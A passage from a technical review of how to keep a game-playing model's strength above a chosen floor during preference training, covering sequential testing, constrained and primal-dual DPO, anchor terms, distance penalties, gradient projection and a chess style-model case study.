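where e₀ and e₁ are the two bounds, ê is the measured change in normalized Elo, and 347.4 is 800/ln 10, the constant that converts the scale.

In July 2025, a change that removed some constants from the engine's code passed even though it lost slightly more games than it won. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250724-0756* (2025), a page from a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, lists 81,589 wins, 81,678 losses and 154,013 draws over 317,280 games. This is a change of −0.192 normalized Elo, or about −0.1 ordinary Elo. The formula then gives 317,280 × 2 × 0.558/347.4² = 2.93, which matches the value on the page. The software counted this as a pass. The change also passed a second test with more thinking time, after another 174,816 games.

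Tests need fewer games when the result is clearer. In August 2025, another simplification passed the same bounds after only 16,352 games, with 4,336 wins and 4,090 losses (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20250824-1755*, 2025).

Fishtest also needs fewer games because it scores them in pairs. The two versions play each opening twice with the colours swapped, and the pair counts as one result worth 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points. If an opening strongly favours White, each version will probably win once, and the total of one point correctly shows no difference between them. If the two games were counted separately, the win and the loss would add noise. In the July match, the variance calculated from pairs was half what it would have been for separate games, so pairing roughly halved the number of games needed.

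The 5 percent error rates apply only at the two bounds. The chance of passing changes gradually between them, approximately as follows.

| True change (normalized Elo) | Chance of passing (%) |
|---|---|
| −1.75 | 5 |
| −1.00 | 32 |
| −0.75 | 50 |
| −0.50 | 68 |
| 0 | 90 |
| +0.25 | 95 |

A pass therefore doesn't prove that the new version is at least as strong as the old one. It also doesn't measure the change in strength, as the guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* points out. The score at the moment of passing tends to overstate the new version's strength, because the test stops when the results look good.

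As with a rolling baseline, small permitted losses can add up. If the developers tried 40 simplifications that each lost half a normalized Elo, about 27 would pass, for a total loss of more than 13. Balachandran shows how to spread one error budget over a long series of updates, which limits the chance of ever accepting a loss beyond the tolerance. To limit the sum of smaller losses, Zhang and colleagues suggest either a fixed reference or a budget for the total loss. Next Chess Move provides a fixed reference for Stockfish by playing 20,000 games between each development version and Stockfish 14.

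Enforcing a limit on the total loss can take many games. Dividing 25 Elo equally among five rounds of preference training leaves 5 Elo for each, which takes 25 times as many games per round, or about 82,000 for each model in the earlier example. Testing against the original model with the full 25 Elo takes far fewer games at first, but just as many once the model has actually lost 20 Elo, because only 5 are left.

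A trainer could use the sequential test to check a floor by setting the hypotheses at −25 and 0 Elo and playing the new model against the old one. Without draws, the test would take about 1,000 games on average for an undamaged model, while a fixed-length match with the same 5 percent error rates would take about 2,100. The guide's usual bounds for engines below 2500 Elo are −10 and 0, which would require about 6,400 games on average. Stockfish's much narrower bounds suit a project with a large network of donated computers and an engine that changes in tiny steps, but few trainers of game-playing models need that precision.

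### Several floors at once

If a model has to stay above separate floors for several tasks or style requests, the trainer can test each floor at the ordinary 5 percent level, without dividing the 5 percent among the tests. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model that should fail is below at least one floor, so it could be accepted only if it passed that floor's test by luck. The chance of this is at most 5 percent, however many other tests there are.

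The drawback, as before, is that good models fail more often. If ten independent tests each have 80 percent power, an undamaged model passes all ten only 11 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent requires about 98 percent power per test. In the chess example, each model would then need about 7,100 games under each of the ten requests, up from 3,300.

Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. They allowed accuracy on each of the ten digits to fall by up to three points, but had only 35 to 37 test images of each. In one version of the experiment, further training raised average accuracy from 94.8 to 95.9 percent. Candidates made by blending the old and new networks also had higher average accuracy than the old network, but every one failed the test. Keeping the old model was correct under their rule, but with so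 few images almost no candidate could have passed.

The chance of wrongly passing a model rises instead when only one of many tests has to succeed, as when a trainer tests 100 candidate models and releases any that passes. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, all of the candidates were slightly below the floor. A single candidate tested at the 5 percent level would rarely have passed, but with 100 candidates, at least one passed in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the 5 percent level by the number of candidates reduced this to 3 percent.

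Choosing one candidate using some of the games and then testing it on new ones usually takes fewer games than dividing the 5 percent among all the candidates. With 70 candidates, dividing it would require about 2.6 times as many games for every candidate, whereas a fresh test involves only the chosen one. The fresh games also give a fairer estimate of its strength, as they did for Badanin's best run. If the chosen model fails, the trainer needs new games to test the runner-up, unless the order of testing was fixed in advance.

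### Several training seeds

A trainer may also want to know whether a training method preserves quality, not just whether one model is still good enough. The number of training runs then matters as well as the number of games. Playing more games reduces the uncertainty about one model, but the trainer needs more runs to see how much the results might vary when the same method is used with a different random seed.

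Singh's experiment with two compression methods shows how large this variation can be. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the parameters, and Singh repeated the compression with five different samples. In five of the eight combinations of model and task, the method that scored higher depended on the sample. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the variation between samples was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error from the questions, so adding more questions would have helped little.

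*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image-generating models, treats each of five training runs as one observation. It calculates the average change and subtracts 2.776 standard errors, the multiplier for a 95 percent interval with five observations. The method passes if the result is above the floor.

Two training methods with the same average loss can get different results on this test if one varies more between runs. If five runs of preference training lose 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 Elo, the average loss is 10 and its standard error is 3.5. The lower limit is then a loss of about 20, which is within the margin of 25, so the method passes. If four runs lose nothing and the fifth loses 50, the average is still 10, but the standard error is 10 and the limit is a loss of about 38, so the method fails.

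The same study sets its margin at half of an earlier method's improvement or twice the standard error of the original model's score, whichever is larger. Because the standard error is larger with fewer test prompts, a small test can make the margin more lenient, which a floor based on users' needs should avoid.

Even when a method passes on average, some of its runs may fall below the floor. Yuan's routing scores varied widely between seeds, and users would get the model from only one seed. The model the trainer intends to release therefore has to pass its own test, on games not used to choose it.

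## Keeping quality above the minimum during training and model selection

A trainer who checks quality only at the end may find that the whole run was wasted. The trainer can instead measure quality during training and adjust the weight on it to meet the floor. Other methods take less compute because they restrict how the model can change without measuring quality during training. A trainer can also reduce the size of the change after training.

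### Adjusting the weight on quality

The Lagrangian method starts from a guess at the right weight on quality and keeps correcting it. The model trains to maximize

A(model) + λ · (Q(model) − Q_min)

where λ, the multiplier, is the current weight on quality. From time to time the trainer measures Q and updates the multiplier with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (Q_min − Q))

The multiplier rises while quality is below the floor and falls while quality is above it, but never drops below zero. Researchers call such methods primal-dual because they alternate between updating the model (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable).

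In the launch-pad game, suppose the floor is 85 percent of runs ending at some pad, λ starts at 1, and η is 10.

| Round | Measured Q | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10 × 0.05 = +0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 83% | 10 × 0.02 = +0.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 87% | 10 × (−0.02) = −0.2 | 1.5 |

After the first round, a percentage point of quality counts as much as 1.5 points of alignment gain, and after the second, as much as 1.7. In the third round quality is above the floor, so the multiplier falls and training shifts back towards the favoured pad.

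These measurements are noisy. With 100 runs per round, the standard error on a quality of 85 percent is 3.6 points, so chance alone can move the multiplier by 0.36. More runs reduce the noise, and in a fast game they take little time. Badanin's set-up could measure quality 20 times, using 1,000 games each time, in about 17 minutes.

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) adds a logarithmic barrier to the training loss instead of learning a multiplier. The barrier is a penalty that grows steeply as the model approaches a limit. For a single floor, it works like a multiplier of μ/(Q − Q_min), capped at 1/μ. The setting μ shrinks during training, so the limit is soft at first and almost hard by the end. With μ = 0.1, the weight on quality is 1 when the model is ten points above the floor, 5 at two points above, and 10 at or below the floor. With μ = 0.01, those weights become 0.1, 0.5 and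 100.

Dhillon and colleagues optimized the task and put limits on behaviour. A quality floor reverses these roles, but the mathematics is the same. In one experiment, a language model with seven billion parameters learned to follow instructions while keeping its average response between 75 and 100 tokens. It averaged 88, compared with 122 without the limits, and its task loss hardly changed. In another, they set minimums for helpfulness and harmlessness. Models with learned multipliers overshot the minimums and ended with a task loss of at least 0.822, while the barrier gave losses between 0.804 and 0.820. The difference is small compared with the spread of about 0.3 across test examples. They also found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate, which is a more practical objection to using them.

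All these limits apply to averages, so a model can meet them and still play a few disastrous games. Requiring every output to meet the minimum is very hard to achieve. A trainer could instead require it of a certain share of outputs, for instance that at least 98 percent of chess moves lose less than three pawns. The same training method can enforce this, with the share of acceptable moves in place of Q.

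### Why quality tends to end at the floor

When quality is well above the floor, the multiplier keeps falling until it reaches zero, and the objective is then A alone. If increasing the alignment gain reduces quality, further training brings quality back down to the floor. This is called complementary slackness: at the solution, λ · (Q − Q_min) = 0, so either the multiplier is zero or quality is exactly at the minimum. Quality stays above the floor only if the two aims don't conflict, because the model with the largest alignment gain already plays well enough.

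The optimizer will therefore use up even a generous margin whenever doing so improves behaviour at all. The acceptance floor is also a bad training target, because a model exactly at the floor will almost always fail the acceptance test. For a chess model rated 1800 with a margin of 25 Elo, the trainer could aim for 1790 during training and keep 1775 as the floor.

Real runs don't land exactly on the limit, as the overshooting models show. They can also undershoot it, particularly if the multiplier swings back and forth.

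### Oscillation and the optimistic update

The two-action example from *IncentRL* shows how this happens. The floor on the task return is 0.8, and the action that earns the full return is better than the one that fits the preference whenever λ is above log 4, or about 1.386. If λ starts at 1.38 and the step size is 0.1, the model takes the action that fits the preference, so Q is 0 and λ rises by 0.08 to 1.46. The model then takes the other action, so Q is 1 and λ falls by 0.02 per round. After four rounds, λ is back at 1.38 and the cycle repeats.

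Q averages exactly 0.8 over the cycle, but no single version of the model has a Q of 0.8, and one version in five has a Q of zero. Standard guarantees for primal-dual training often cover only the average over all rounds, so they may not hold for the last version, even if that is the one the trainer releases.

A penalty on distance from the reference model makes the switch less abrupt, but the multiplier can still overshoot. It keeps rising while quality is below the floor, so it is already too high by the time quality reaches the floor. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which the model may take a rewarded action at most 30 percent of the time. The reference model already takes it 30 percent of the time, and with β = 0.05 the right multiplier is 1. With a multiplier of 0.95, the best policy takes the action 54 percent of the time, and with 1.05 it does so only 14 percent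 of the time. In their simulation, ordinary updates kept oscillating around the solution.

Their remedy, the optimistic primal-dual method, anticipates the next update by replacing the current shortfall with twice the current shortfall minus the previous one. In the launch-pad example, the shortfall was 5 points in the first round and 2 in the second. The ordinary rule raises λ from 1.5 to 1.7. The optimistic rule uses 2 × 2 − 5 = −1 point and lowers λ to 1.4, because quality is recovering fast enough to reach the floor without a higher λ.

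Li and colleagues prove that the last version of the model converges to the solution if training can set every output's probability freely. For a neural network, they prove only that it gets close, with a remaining error that depends on how accurate the updates are. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to be helpful subject to a safety limit. The model trained with optimistic updates met the limit with a competitive reward, while the one trained with ordinary updates ended up less safe. They set high learning rates to make ordinary updates unstable, so optimistic updates may help less at lower rates.

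### Constrained training on preference pairs

Measuring Q sets the weight on quality, but the model also needs data to learn quality from, which in preference training means a second set of pairs. A chess trainer would have one set labelled for style and another in which an engine has marked the better move in each pair. However, DPO needs labels for the combined objective, and neither set has them.

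Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, solve this in two stages. They first run ordinary DPO on the behaviour pairs, which gives a model π₁. They then train the final model on the other pairs, with a loss that includes the multiplier. Applied to a quality floor, with b as the better move and c as the worse one, the original reference model cancels out of their formula and leaves

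loss = −log σ( (β/λ) · [ log( π(b|x) / π₁(b|x) ) − log( π(c|x) / π₁(c|x) ) ] )

This is again the DPO loss, with the first-stage style model as the reference and β/λ in place of β. When quality is too low, the multiplier λ rises, which lowers β/λ and lets the second stage move further from the style model towards good play. With β = 0.1, β/λ is 0.1 when λ = 1 and 0.025 when λ = 4.

Their own experiments traded helpfulness against harm, with a separate cost model estimating how harmful the answers were. In most of them, the multiplier stayed fixed at a value from 1 to 4. An adaptive version started from a model trained with a multiplier of 2 and ran for 20 more steps, which took under an hour. The multiplier rose while the cost was above the threshold, then fell once the cost dropped below it.

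They also varied the threshold. In the next table, higher scores are better, and a higher threshold permits more harm.

| Cost threshold | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

The trade-off goes in the expected direction but is very steep. Raising the threshold from 1.495 to 1.5 gained 5.7 points of helpfulness, so a tiny error in the threshold would have produced quite a different model. Harmlessness is the cost with its sign reversed, so the model trained with a limit of 1.495 exceeded that limit in the test, with an average cost of 3.05. Du and colleagues used one cost model for training and another for testing, which may explain the mismatch. For a game, this is a reason to measure Q during training with the same opponent and settings as in the final test.

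They chose 1.495 because it gave a good balance, so the threshold was tuned rather than fixed in advance as a requirement. The results are also hard to reconcile with their claim that adapting the multiplier greatly improved the model. On the same two scorers, a version with a fixed multiplier of 3 got 10.60 for harmlessness and 0.14 for helpfulness, better on both than three of the four adaptive runs in the table.

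### Anchor terms

An anchor term is a simpler addition to the DPO loss. The most common kind rewards the probability of the preferred output itself:

loss = −log σ(preference gap) − α · log π(w|x)

In an earlier example, training lowered the preferred move's log-probability by 2 and the rejected move's by 10, for a DPO loss of 0.37 at β = 0.1. Leaving the preferred move's log-probability unchanged and lowering the rejected move's by 8 gives the same loss. An anchor with α = 0.1 makes the total loss 0.2 higher for the first outcome than for the second, so training now favours the second.

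The size of α matters only in relation to β. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes the preferred output's log-probability up with a strength of β/2, or 0.05 at β = 0.1, and this push weakens as the gap grows. The anchor's push stays at α throughout. With α = 1 it would be 20 times as strong as the preference signal from the first step, and the run would amount to supervised training on the preferred outputs with a little preference training mixed in. (The next section covers the anchor weights in Badanin's chess model.)

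An anchor on the preferred outputs protects those outputs and perhaps similar ones, but it didn't prevent the loss of routing accuracy in Yuan's experiment. If the preferred outputs contain weak moves, the anchor will reinforce them. Anchoring the model to good moves from its original training games would address quality more directly, but it would require extra data and computing.

### How strong a distance penalty should be

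The strength of the usual penalty on divergence from the reference model, β, is hard to interpret. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, shows that when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the odds of success at the exact optimum are e^(1/β) times the reference model's. Suppose a chess model pushes a pawn on 29 percent of its moves before fine-tuning, and is then given a reward of 1 for each pawn move and 0 for any other. The optimal share of pawn moves is 53 percent at β = 1, 75 percent at β = 0.5 and over 99.9 percent at β = 0.1.

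The optimum multiplies the probability of all pawn pushes in a position by the same factor, so the model would still favour the pushes it favoured before. It would lose strength only by pushing a pawn when another kind of move was better. Real training can do more damage. *Style-Debiased DPO* points out that a model can overshoot the optimum if training goes on too long, and attributes a late drop in its own test scores to overshooting.

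The same paper shows that the optimum's divergence from the reference model is at most the gain in reward divided by β. If the behaviour reward for a whole game rises by 0.5 at β = 0.1, the limit is 5 nats. Under the square-root inequality from earlier, that limit is too loose to guarantee anything about game results. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 points per hundred games would require a β of 25, which leaves almost no room to change the behaviour.

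The penalty also treats gains and losses in a move's probability differently. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the penalty is large when the new model gives substantial probability to something the reference model rated unlikely. Raising a move from 0.1 percent to 10 percent produces a divergence of 0.37 nats, while lowering it from 10 percent to 0.1 percent produces only 0.10. Yet the loss is more serious when that move is the only one that saves the game.

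Developers of leading language models disagree about whether to use the penalty in reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that GLM-5's developers removed it in 2026 to speed up improvement, while DeepSeek-R1's objective includes it and the Kimi K3 report doesn't mention one. These developers want the model to move away from its starting point because they are training it to become more capable, a reason that doesn't apply to preference training for style.

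Those who keep the penalty mostly choose its strength by trial and error. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) vary the strength from one preference pair to the next in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) combines a preference loss with an optional anchor term and a divergence penalty whose weight falls to zero over the run, so the penalty stabilizes early training but no longer restrains the model at the end.

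*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) derives the penalty strength, β, from a game between two players. One chooses a model to collect as much reward as possible over time, while the other watches its outputs to test whether they still come from the reference model. The first player's best strategy is the solution to ordinary training with a divergence penalty, with β set to yield the most reward per unit of statistical distinguishability. The paper also gives a procedure for learning this β. In experiments with models of one and eight billion parameters, the procedure gave a competitive balance between gaining new reward and keeping old skills.

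That is a principled way to choose β, but it does not take Q into account. A chess model that began to blunder once in 200 moves would be hard to detect, even though it would blunder in about 18 percent of forty-move games. A trainer who has set a quality floor can instead try several values of β and, among the models that meet the floor, keep the one with the largest alignment gain.

### Removing the part of an update that hurts skill

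Sun and colleagues try to remove only the part of each update that interferes with existing skills. They take small sets of general examples, such as questions that test truthfulness, and calculate the gradient of the model's loss on each set. A gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. They then subtract from each safety update g whatever lies along those directions. For a single direction u of length 1, the new update is

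g′ = g − (g·u) u

For example, if a model had two parameters, with a safety update of (3, 4) and u equal to (1, 0), subtracting the part of the update along u would leave (0, 4). To a first approximation, a small step in this direction doesn't change the loss on the general examples. The subtraction also removes changes that would have improved the general skill, so the method aims only to preserve that skill.

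They tested this on two chat models and compared it with other remedies. The next table shows part of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO on safety data. StrongReject measures how well the model refuses harmful requests, and the other tests measure general skills.

| Method | StrongReject | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 0.3 |
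| DPO, parameters averaged with the original | 73.2 | 63.4 | 70.4 | 1.3 |
| DPO with 10,000 general examples mixed in | 57.3 | 64.5 | 71.4 | 2.6 |
| DPO with projection | 85.9 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 3.1 |

If the owner had allowed IFEval to fall by up to five points, plain DPO would have missed that floor by a wide margin, and the other three methods would have met it. Of those three, projection kept by far the largest safety gain, while mixing in general examples protected the old skills but left almost no safety gain. Even projection improved refusals less than DPO did. When the researchers applied projection to supervised training followed by DPO, IFEval ended at 57.7, which would have been below the floor. Projection reduces interference, but it doesn't keep the loss within a chosen limit.

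The protection also depends on which examples are used to calculate the directions. On the other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO lowered accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, from 3.3 to 1.6 percent. Accuracy was 3.2 percent with directions from truthfulness examples, but only 1.9 percent with directions from helpfulness examples. The directions also become outdated during training. Recalculating them every five steps gave 3.4 percent, while keeping the initial ones gave 1.5 percent, no better than plain DPO. Someone training a chess model would need examples from every condition that has a quality floor, including each style request.

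Sun and colleagues found that 100 to 200 examples per direction were enough. Supervised training took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection, 2 hours 56 minutes with it, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in instead.

### Scaling down the change after training

Averaging the new parameters with the old ones, as in the third row of that table, needs no further training. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* combines a version of this averaging with an explicit minimum. Its author, Nan Li, trained a two-billion-parameter model to play dialogue games for the LM Playschool Challenge, a competition. The scores below are clemscores, which combine Played and Quality.

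| Stage | Training data | Development score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 13.05 |
| Supervised training | 9,522 successful episodes from many games | 43.85 |
| First round of DPO | 1,905 pairs from Wordle | 46.83 |
| Second round of DPO | 1,906 pairs from Wordle | 45.52 |
| Third round of DPO | 77 pairs from the model's own Wordle games | 48.52 |
| Scaling the change | none | 50.43 |

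Supervised training produced most of the improvement, mainly by getting the model to finish its games. The model still failed at Wordle, where it repeated rejected guesses or offered words of the wrong length. The first two rounds of DPO targeted these faults one turn at a time. The preferred output was a real reply from a successful game, and the rejected output was the same reply with one deliberate error, such as a repeat of the previous guess or a four-letter word. Both followed the same conversation, so they differed only in the few tokens that made the reply right or wrong.

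For the third round, the model played Wordle and tried two different replies at several early points. Each pair consisted of the reply that led to the better game and the one that led to the worse game.

In an earlier attempt, Nan Li trained the model on 3,973 pairs of whole dialogues, each pairing a successful game with a failed one, and the score fell from 43.85 to 12.35. The model had begun to write explanatory sentences before its moves, which broke the format in Wordle, Codenames and other games. When Li used successful games only from six stronger models, the score rose to only 25.76.

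Given the squeezing effect, we would expect this collapse with such long outputs. But nobody measured the probabilities, and the two kinds of training also did not cover the same games. Horst and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem with their whole-dialogue DPO.

The gains from turn-level pairs are much less certain than the collapse. In a separate set of runs on one machine, the first round of DPO again helped, by 1.5 points, but the second and third rounds each changed the score in the opposite direction from the earlier runs. The development set has only 67 episodes. Software errors also caused two further training stages to leave the model unchanged, and the scores for these identical parameters, 43.35, 43.85 and 44.09, give a measure of the noise.

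By this point the best game-players had lost several points on general benchmarks. Nan Li therefore scaled down everything the model had learned since the start:

W(s) = W_base + s · Δ

W_base is the original model's parameters and Δ is the total change from training, so s = 0 gives the original model and s = 1 the fully trained one. A parameter that training moved from 0.40 to 0.60 would be 0.57 at s = 0.85. The value of s was chosen to maximize the general benchmark score while keeping the game score at or above a minimum. The paper calls that minimum a "paired interactive gate" but gives no value for it, so readers can't tell how large a loss of game skill would have been acceptable.

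The chosen value was 0.85. Two evaluations gave game scores of 50.82 and 50.03, which average to the 50.43 in the table, and the merged model entered in the competition scored 48.70 and 49.10. Scaling evidently did not measurably lower the overall game score. On the competition's larger set of games, the score rose from 10.67 for the original model to 38.92. The general score barely changed, from 44.24 to 44.14, but its component scores changed more.

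| General benchmark | Original model | Submitted model |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.00 | 30.47 |
| CLadder (causal reasoning) | 48.51 | 46.53 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 64.78 | 56.43 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 68.52 | 51.85 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 40.71 | 38.05 |

Four of the five scores fell, and their average dropped from 55.6 to 48.2. Only the gain on BBH offset these losses. The original model's BBH score of exactly zero suggests that it was failing on answer format, so much of the gain may come from corrected formatting rather than better reasoning. With a five-point margin on each benchmark, the model would have failed on IFEval and EQ-Bench. Nan Li acknowledges this and says a stronger claim would require a floor for each component.

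The overall game score also failed to show a loss in Wordle, because gains elsewhere offset it. Before scaling, the model completed all three Wordle games in the development set. At s = 0.85 it completed none, because it again guessed words of the wrong length, a fault that the first round of DPO had addressed. A small reduction in the parameter change undid the repair, at least in those three games.

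It's also unclear how much scaling contributed to the final result, since the competition didn't score an unscaled version. Another team, DAIR, started from the same model and used only supervised training. Its entry scored 46.01 on the games and 44.35 on the general benchmarks, better on both. When DAIR added DPO, the game score rose to 49.60 and the general score fell to 43.53.

Scaling didn't help with later training either. After choosing s, Nan Li continued DPO from the scaled model in five ways, and every version scored below 50.43, with the best at 48.92. Scaling the best version's change to 0.95 lowered its score to 48.08, and scaling it to 0.90 lowered the score to 46.68. A partly scaled model's score can fall outside the range of the two endpoints' scores, so a trainer needs to measure it by playing games at each value of s rather than interpolate.

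Trying many values takes little compute, but it is a form of model selection, so it protects quality only on what the development games cover. Across the competition's eleven entries, scores on the public games correlated strongly with scores on hidden games of the same kinds (0.93), but only weakly with scores on unfamiliar games (0.30).

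## A chess model trained to follow style requests

In October 2026, Badanin released the chess model CHSM8 with the most detailed results so far on how much playing strength a model loses in preference training. CHSM8 is meant for entertainment and sparring, so it has to play in the requested style and still be a challenging opponent.

The closest earlier system, *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026), adds a trained side branch to a strong chess network that is kept frozen. The branch adjusts the network's output to fit a text prompt. Siu and Istead judged the system mainly by how well it predicted human moves, which doesn't show whether a prompt makes it lose more games. Badanin played 2,000 games under each request, before and after preference training.

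### Training on matching and mismatched descriptions

The model has 210 million parameters and first learned to predict moves from 1.07 billion human games. It then learned to use text by training on 27 million examples, each pairing one player's half of a game with five descriptions of that player's style. Language models wrote the descriptions from the moves and a list of measured features, such as sacrifices, castling and pawn advances. Every described player was rated at least 2200.

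Preference training came last. Each pair contains one real game y, its own description c⁺ and a description c⁻ of some other game. The loss is

loss = −log σ( β·[Δ(y|c⁺) − Δ(y|c⁻)] ) + λ₁·NLL(y|c⁺) + λ₂·Σ KL(π_ref‖π)

Δ is the change in the log-probability of the described player's moves since the start of training. NLL is the negative log-probability of those moves, and the sum is over the positions in the game. Both are computed under the right description. The released model used β = 0.5 and a weight of 1 on both anchor terms.

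The second anchor reverses the usual direction of the KL penalty. This suits a quality floor because it strongly protects moves the model already plays, including those that are the only way to save a game. It is less effective at preventing new blunders.

The effective strength of the first anchor depends on whether NLL is summed or averaged, which the formula doesn't specify. If NLL is a sum over the game, like Δ, its push at the start of training is four times that of the preference signal. If it is an average over the 33 or so moves one side makes, its push is about an eighth of the preference signal's. Anyone copying the weight of 1 would need to know which definition was used.

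With pairs like these, the model can widen the preference gap by making the game very unlikely under any wrong description, even if the game also becomes less likely under the right one. This happened in early runs on a simpler version of the model, where the first anchor was weak. Under the right description, real moves lost 0.34 nats of log-probability each, making a typical move about 29 percent less likely, and the rating fell by 50 to 145 Elo. With an anchor weight of 1, the model regained 40 to 85 Elo under risky requests and followed the requested style almost as well.

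Similar pairs exist for models that take images or sound. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, paired the same answer with an intact image and a cropped one, because they had found that ordinary DPO worked about as well with all the images removed. They also added an anchor term because they had seen the preferred answers become less likely. Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, applied the method to questions about audio recordings. Accuracy rose from 56.0 to 71.4 percent with the full loss, but only to 64.0 percent without the anchor. Removing either of the other two terms lowered accuracy less. Unlike in the chess runs, the model still improved without the anchor.

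Even with both anchors, the released chess model learned almost entirely by making moves less likely under wrong descriptions. The average negative log-probability per move rose from 3.09 to 3.60 nats under wrong descriptions and from 2.81 to 2.85 under right ones. The run took 20 minutes on one graphics processor and used 2 percent of the available games. A run over all the games raised the wrong-description figure to 4.08, but the resulting model traded queens early in 58.7 percent of games when asked to, compared with 66.5 percent for the short run.

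### Strength under each request

The next table compares the model before and after preference training, with 2,000 games per request against Stockfish limited to 2000 Elo. The behaviours measured are the share of games in which the queens are off the board within 40 half-moves, the share of the model's moves made with a pawn, the share of its castling moves that are queenside, and the share of its moves that give check.

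| Request | Behaviour (%) | Elo | Change in Elo | Centipawn loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1792 → 1797 | +5 | 217 → 217 |
| Trade queens early | 53.0 → 66.5 | 1827 → 1784 | −43 | 196 → 212 |
| Push pawns aggressively | 29.0 → 31.9 | 1819 → 1742 | −77 | 217 → 242 |
| Castle queenside and storm with pawns | 97.3 → 99.7 | 1761 → 1717 | −44 | 243 → 274 |
| Attack the king at all costs | 7.6 → 7.5 | 1752 → 1647 | −105 | 242 → 280 |

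Badanin gives an error of ±21 Elo for a rating based on 2,000 games. The error on the difference between two such ratings is about ±30, so all four drops in rating are larger than chance would explain. All four also exceed the wider margin of ±38, which allows for making four comparisons at once.

Suppose the owner had set a margin of 25 Elo and used the non-inferiority test described earlier. The 90 percent interval for each change is about ±25 Elo. Without a request, the interval runs from −20 to +30, so the model passes. It fails under the pawn and attack requests, where even the favourable end of the interval is a loss of more than 50. It also fails under the queen-trade and castling requests, but the favourable ends of those intervals are losses of 18 and 19, which are within the margin, so the true losses might be acceptable.

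If the floor had been measured only without a request, the model would therefore have passed, even though it scores about 8 fewer points per hundred games when asked to push pawns or attack. Some training set-ups make a floor measured this way impossible to fail. In early runs, Badanin froze the chess layers and fixed the signal that the text layers produce when there is no text, so the model played exactly as before without a request, however badly it might play with one. The chess layers did change in the released model, but their learning rate was 500 times lower than that of the text layers.

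The choice of baseline also matters. Before preference training, asking for queen trades made the model 35 Elo stronger than asking for nothing. Afterwards it made the model 13 Elo weaker, which is within the noise. If each request is compared with its own earlier rating, the queen-trade request shows a loss of 43 Elo. If every request must instead reach 1767, which is 25 below the old rating without a request, the queen-trade request passes with its new rating of 1784. The other three requests would fail under either rule. The shared floor seems reasonable for a practice partner, because a user who asks for queen trades has no particular claim to a stronger opponent.

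After preference training, the model also appeared worse at imitating named players, which an Elo test would not reveal. Given the right name, the supervised model predicted 56.2 percent of a player's moves in unseen games, and the preference-trained model predicted 55.5 percent. The standard error is about 0.2 points, so the drop is small but probably real. Badanin points out that the preference pairs contained style descriptions but no player names.

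### Obedience or bad play

The attack prompt included a request to "sacrifice material for the initiative", and a model that follows it should lose more games against an accurate opponent. The fall to 1647 Elo may therefore mean that the model is doing what the user asked, or simply that it is playing badly.

Badanin leaned towards the first reading when choosing among about 70 training runs. The measure was the attack gap, the rating under the attack request minus the rating without one. It was −40 before preference training and −150 after. The argument is that if a model plays as well as ever without a request, a large negative gap suggests that the model takes the request literally, gives up material without a plan and loses. Badanin therefore counted a more negative gap as better, along with more queen trades, more pawn moves, more queenside castling and a higher rating without a request.

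Each of these five signals was scaled by how much it varied among 20 leading runs. With equal weights, losing another 24 Elo under the attack request counted the same as a 2.1-percentage-point increase in queen trades. Badanin also warned that the attack gap is unreliable and can't distinguish faithful attacking from bad play.

Some evidence supports the obedience reading. Every run that followed the other style requests more closely also had a larger attack gap, between −91 and −185. The gap also grew without any preference training when Badanin amplified the text's influence during play. It was −209 at a strength that matched the preference-trained models' style, and −417 at a higher strength. Under the attack request, the preference-trained model also traded queens early in 8 percent of games, down from 14 percent, as an attacker might. And when it played another neural network instead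 of Stockfish, preference training did increase the share of checks.

But against Stockfish, where the rating fell, the share of checks didn't rise. The training games didn't link sacrifices with losing either, since players who sacrificed material won 53.8 percent of the time. A model that imitated these games faithfully would attack like a strong player. The model had no examples of deliberately weak play to copy, and before preference training, telling it to play badly on purpose didn't change its rating. Only requests for specific bad habits lowered its rating substantially. For example, a request to bring the queen out early and push random pawns lowered it to 1637. After preference training, the request to attack had nearly the same effect.

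Preference training also lowered the model's rating by 43 Elo under the request to trade queens. Obedience doesn't easily explain this drop either, because trading queens doesn't require giving up material, and the supervised model did it while playing better than usual.

The mismatched pairs may explain why ratings fall when the model is given a style request but don't change without one. Suppose a quiet, well-played game is paired with a description of a wild attack. Training then makes every move of that game less likely under that description, including the good ones. The second anchor doesn't prevent this because it applies only under the right description. So when a user asks for an attack and the position turns quiet, the model may have learned to avoid the sound quiet moves without learning what to play instead. Nobody has tested this.

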